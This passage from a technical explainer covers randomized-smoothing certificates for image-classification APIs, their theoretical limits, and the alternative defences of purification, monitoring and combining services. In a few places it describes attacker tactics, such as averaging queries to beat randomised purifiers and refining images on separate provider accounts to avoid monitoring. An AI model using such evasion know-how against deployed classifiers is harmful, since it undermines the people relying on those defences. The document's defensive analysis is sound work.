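|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 55 | 74 | Any amount |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 5.5 | 7.4 | 29 |
| 50 by 50 pixels | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Whole picture | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.3 |

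A radius of 0.5 covers a change of 8 grey levels in a square of 9 by 9 pixels, but it does not cover turning one pixel from black to white, which has a norm of 1.73.

The radius is only a lower limit, so the vote may still hold up against an attack outside it. A customer can test this by attacking the smoothed classifier with changes of 8 grey levels and counting how many labels stay the same. The result would be empirical evidence, which a stronger attack could overturn.

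### Converting between norms

In general, if no value changes by more than r, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most r√d, where d is the number of values. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. It is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 radius of R also guarantees an ℓ1 radius of R. Cullen and colleagues give one formula for all such cases. A radius r in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius in the ℓq norm of

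min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r,

with 1/∞ counted as zero.

For images, the ℓ1 guarantee can be better than this formula gives. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so squaring a change never makes it larger. A change with an ℓ1 norm of 4 therefore has an ℓ2 norm of at most 2. In general, an ℓ2 radius R above 1 guarantees an ℓ1 radius of R².

Some attackers may change a few values in an image by any amount. If values range from 0 to 1, changing k of them produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most √k. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee protection against arbitrary changes to even one value, while a radius slightly above 2 protects against arbitrary changes to any four.

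### Why a different kind of noise would not close the gap

Three papers from 2020 give strong reasons to think that no noise suits the ℓ∞ norm as well as Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument that is easiest to follow. A certificate based only on vote shares has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced those shares. One such classifier adds up all the values in an image and chooses its label by whether the total is above a threshold.

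With σ = 0.25, the noise changes the total of 150,528 values by about 97 in a typical copy, because positive and negative draws mostly cancel. Brightening every value by one grey level raises the total by 590, since nothing cancels. A person can't see this change, but it moves the total by six standard deviations, so this classifier can easily tell the two sets of noisy copies apart. The noise in the total grows with √d while the effect of brightening grows with d, so the largest brightening that the noise can hide shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

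Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on the ℓ∞ radius that can be certified with noise whose values are drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with mean zero. If the leading label has 90% of the votes and its rival has 10%, the radius is at most 1.74 times what Gaussian noise of the same strength gives. To certify a radius of 8 grey levels on a 224-by-224 image with that vote, Gaussian noise needs σ = 9.5, and any other noise of this kind needs at least σ = 5.4.

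The general limit is looser when the vote is more one-sided. If 99.9% of the votes go to one label, the standard deviation must be at least 0.54. A second theorem raises this minimum to about 1.2 for a narrower family of noise distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Both figures are lower limits, so noise this weak may not be enough. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 3.9.

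Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the requirement that the noise be independent across values. They show that for the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d, the number of values, for at least 99% of them. Four times as many values therefore require twice the standard deviation. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost the best possible way to get an ℓ∞ certificate from smoothing.

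"Almost" applies to the growth with picture size, and the constant in their bound is quite loose. For 8 grey levels, 150,528 values and a 90% to 10% vote, the bound requires an average noise level of only about 0.24. It does not rule out unusual, correlated noise working at this size, although nobody has found any that does.

The broadest result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They even allow a different noise distribution for every picture. They ask for two properties:

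- **Robustness:** if a label has clearly more than half of the votes at one picture, it keeps at least half at every picture within the certified distance.
- **Accuracy:** for any two pictures at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives noticeably different vote shares.

The second condition rules out noise so strong that every picture looks the same. Yang and colleagues prove that the two conditions together limit the ℓ∞ radius to a constant divided by √d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii to constants that do not depend on the picture's size. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d in all three norms.

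In the ℓ∞ norm, the accuracy condition is stricter than it looks, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild because any base classifier may be the one that tells the two pictures apart. Two pictures that differ in only one value, black in one and white in the other, count as 1 apart, but an image classifier doesn't need to distinguish them. A classifier that relies only on coarse shapes could therefore tolerate more noise than the theorem assumes. This makes the measured loss of accuracy at σ = 1 as important as the theorem for judging what is possible on real photographs.

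### Ways around the limit

All three results concern methods that use only the vote shares. Yang and colleagues note that more information about the base classifier could support larger certificates. They describe an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that does this by computing many more statistics, but it is 100 times slower than ordinary certification. An API customer would probably have to pay for more calls as well.

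Yang and colleagues also proved their limit for two labels, so a method that used the votes for many labels together might avoid it. Existing methods use only the votes for the top two labels and treat each label separately, so the limit still applies to them. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) is a later theoretical study of the same problem.

Other work concerns ℓ2 radii. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which is separate from Sun and colleagues' method of a similar name, starts from Wu and colleagues' bound on the ℓ2 radius. The bound is 5/√d times the distance within which a given share of the noise falls. This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' finding that the ℓ2 radius does not have to shrink as d grows.

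The two results agree once the noise is specified. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a typical length of σ√d, so the √d in Wu and colleagues' bound cancels and the bound becomes about 5σ, or 1.25 at σ = 0.25. The bound shrinks with picture size only if the length of the noise grows more slowly than √d.

The limits on smoothing do not apply to methods that use the network's weights, such as bound propagation. API customers cannot use those methods, so the limits matter more to them than to providers.

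### Noise for other kinds of change

For the ℓ1 norm, other noise does help. Yang and colleagues found that the best shape for the noise is a cube, which means drawing each value uniformly between −λ and λ. If a label has a vote share of p, uniform noise certifies an ℓ1 radius of 2λ(p − ½).

ImageNet classifiers trained on uniform noise certified more pictures than earlier ones that used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, uniform noise certified 49% of pictures and Laplace noise 40%. At a radius of 4, the figures were 25% and 14%. Further training to keep predictions stable under noise raised the uniform results to 55% at radius 1 and 39% at radius 4.

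An API customer has little reason to switch from Gaussian to uniform noise. Published diffusion models already remove Gaussian noise, but a customer who used uniform noise would have to train a new denoiser. With an existing denoiser, and without training a classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 29.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 2, which covers an ℓ1 radius of 4. Their classifier was also stronger, so the comparison does not show that Gaussian noise is better for ℓ1 changes.

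Uniform noise is also almost useless against a change to the whole picture. At a standard deviation of 0.25, Kumar and colleagues' formula limits its ℓ∞ radius to about 0.0015 of a grey level. The noise keeps every value within λ of the original. After a slight brightening, at least one of the 150,528 noisy values will almost certainly fall outside its old range, and some base classifier can use that to recognise the altered picture.

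Yang and colleagues worked out the best noise shape for the ℓ∞ norm too, a complicated many-sided solid that is hard to sample from. In high dimensions, a sphere does nearly as well. In their CIFAR-10 tests, spherical noise, which includes Gaussian noise, beat the alternatives. For attackers who can change only a limited number of values, but by any amount, Blum and colleagues cite a method by Lee and colleagues that uses discrete noise.

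### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate applies only to pictures that go through the wrapper, meaning the noise, denoising and voting steps around the API. If a company sends uploads through the wrapper but lets its search tool call the API directly, an altered picture can still cause errors in the search tool. The provider's other customers get no protection either.

A certified label can also be wrong, so a customer needs certified accuracy on labelled pictures as well as radii. The vote lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. An attacker who wants to overload human reviewers may be satisfied with an abstention.

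Many ordinary changes to a picture are far outside any radius that smoothing can certify:

- **Moving or rotating the picture:** If neighbouring values typically differ by 10 grey levels, shifting the whole picture by one pixel produces an ℓ2 change of about 15.
- **Adding a patch:** A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1% of the picture. If it changes each value by half the full range, the norm is about 17.
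- **Photographing a new scene:** A second photograph of the same object from another angle can differ in nearly every value. A certificate for the first photograph says nothing useful about it.

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates based on ordinary norms are unlikely to cover rotations and other geometric attacks. Researchers have designed separate certificates for some of these attacks, including patches such as stickers. The customer would need one for each kind of change, because enlarging an ℓ2 radius to cover a sticker would take far too much noise.

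### Certified robustness and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and may make it less secure. They accept that the guarantees are mathematically valid, but worry that the word "certified" leads people to expect more than a lower limit on how far an input must move before its label changes.

They mainly argue that an altered picture can receive a certificate too. Its radius may tend to be smaller because the picture lies near a boundary, but this is only a rule of thumb. Attackers can also make a kind of change that the certificate doesn't measure. The defender has to cover every weakness because an attacker needs to find only one.

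Critics also object to how researchers report results. A radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know how far apart normal images in the same dataset are. Good results on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to a company's own images. Comparisons between methods often leave out how much computing time and memory each one uses, which a user needs to know to choose between them.

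This could lead to what Cullen and colleagues call "security theater". A company that believes its model is certified against attacks may neglect monitoring, access controls and further testing. They see a similar risk in privacy, where developers who are less open about how their systems work could use privacy guarantees merely as advertising.

One of the two replies the paper considers is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues agree in principle, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behavior with the privacy analogy rather than with observations of companies that use certified models. A company that keeps its other safeguards and keeps the radii private would lose no security by adding a certificate.

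Cullen and colleagues warn that managers and customers will see claims about certificates and may misread them. They are answering the objection that certificates are still a research tool for technical users, who understand the limits. Their warning is a fair one for anyone who sells a "provably robust" image service. A statement such as "covers changes of up to a third of a grey level across the picture" would be much harder to misread than "certified at 0.5".

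A customer who tests the whole system has a stronger reply, because they know the true labels of the test pictures. Certified accuracy on those pictures therefore rules out successful attacks within the radius on a known share of them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate measures the distance to an adversarial example when the true label is known. The customer can treat the test result as a safety rating for the classifier, without having to use each radius as an alarm for incoming pictures. The test would also expose the classifier in Cullen and colleagues' example, which gives every picture the same label, because its accuracy would be poor.

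A valid certified accuracy also holds against any new attack within its radius, while a result from attack tests may not. GPT-5.4, for example, looked fairly robust against one attack but failed against a newer one at the same limit. But the certified radius is very small for current image APIs. Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate at 0.5 should not reassure a moderation team whose opponents can change every value by 8 grey levels.

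### Alternatives without a proof

Customers who face larger changes have to rely on measures that they can only test. The table compares three of these with the vote:

| Measure | Extra API calls per picture | What it can stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over noisy copies | At least 10 | Any change smaller than the radius | Proof, plus certified accuracy on test pictures |
| Random purification | None | Attacks that learn from repeated queries | Tests against known attacks, and an argument that they slow down |
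| Monitoring uploads | None | Long series of similar pictures | Detection and false-alarm rates in trials |
| Several services | One for each added service | Pictures that fool only some services | Error rates on altered test pictures |

Purification means cleaning the picture before classification, without adding noise or taking a vote. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *PuriDefense*, a purification method for services that handle millions of pictures a day and cannot classify each one many times. They train several small networks to turn adversarial pictures back into the originals. The adversarial pictures come from white-box attacks on unprotected models, so a customer could train the networks without calling the API.

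Using only one of these networks gives poor protection. Guo and colleagues report that a simple version of this approach kept just 5.1% accuracy on ImageNet under strong query-based attacks. The attacker can treat the purifier and the classifier as one system and search for a change that still causes a misclassification after purification.

PuriDefense therefore divides each picture into patches and chooses a purifier at random for each patch. This takes no more computation than using one purifier for the whole picture. It interferes with attackers who estimate a gradient from two queries, because the queries pass through different purifiers. Suppose an attacker takes a step of 0.005 that should raise the classifier's score by 0.001, a slope of 0.2. If the change of purifiers adds another 0.02, the attacker measures a slope of 4.2.

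The attacker can still average many measurements. If the random error is typically 20 times the real effect, averaging about 400 repetitions reduces it to the size of the effect. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that randomness slows these attacks, and that a larger variety of purifiers slows them more. Their analysis gives no distance within which the label is safe, and no assurance against pictures like those Nie and colleagues prepared without querying the target.

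Monitoring has a similar gap. A customer can look for accounts that upload many nearly identical pictures. It can also measure how often the monitor catches simulated attacks and flags honest users. But the customer sees only uploads to its own site. An attacker can open an account with the API provider, refine the picture there and upload only the finished version to the customer. Splitting the search among several accounts would also make it harder to notice.

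Combining services helps if they make different mistakes. A customer could accept a label only when all the services agree and send the other pictures to a reviewer. If the six commercial models tested by Nie and colleagues failed independently, the reported success rates imply that an altered picture would fool all six about 29% of the time at 16 grey levels and about 1% at 8.

The services are unlikely to fail independently, because the attack targets features that many image models share. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the same altered picture made all six models describe the market scene the attack was meant to suggest. Multiplying the services' separate failure rates would make the combination look too safe, so the customer should measure how often they fail together on the same altered pictures.

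A customer can use some of these measures inside the certified wrapper. If several services label each noisy copy and a fixed rule combines their answers, the group counts as one base classifier, and the smoothing theorem still applies. Using three services triples the number of calls. A purifier can also be part of the base classifier, as long as it runs after the customer adds the noise.
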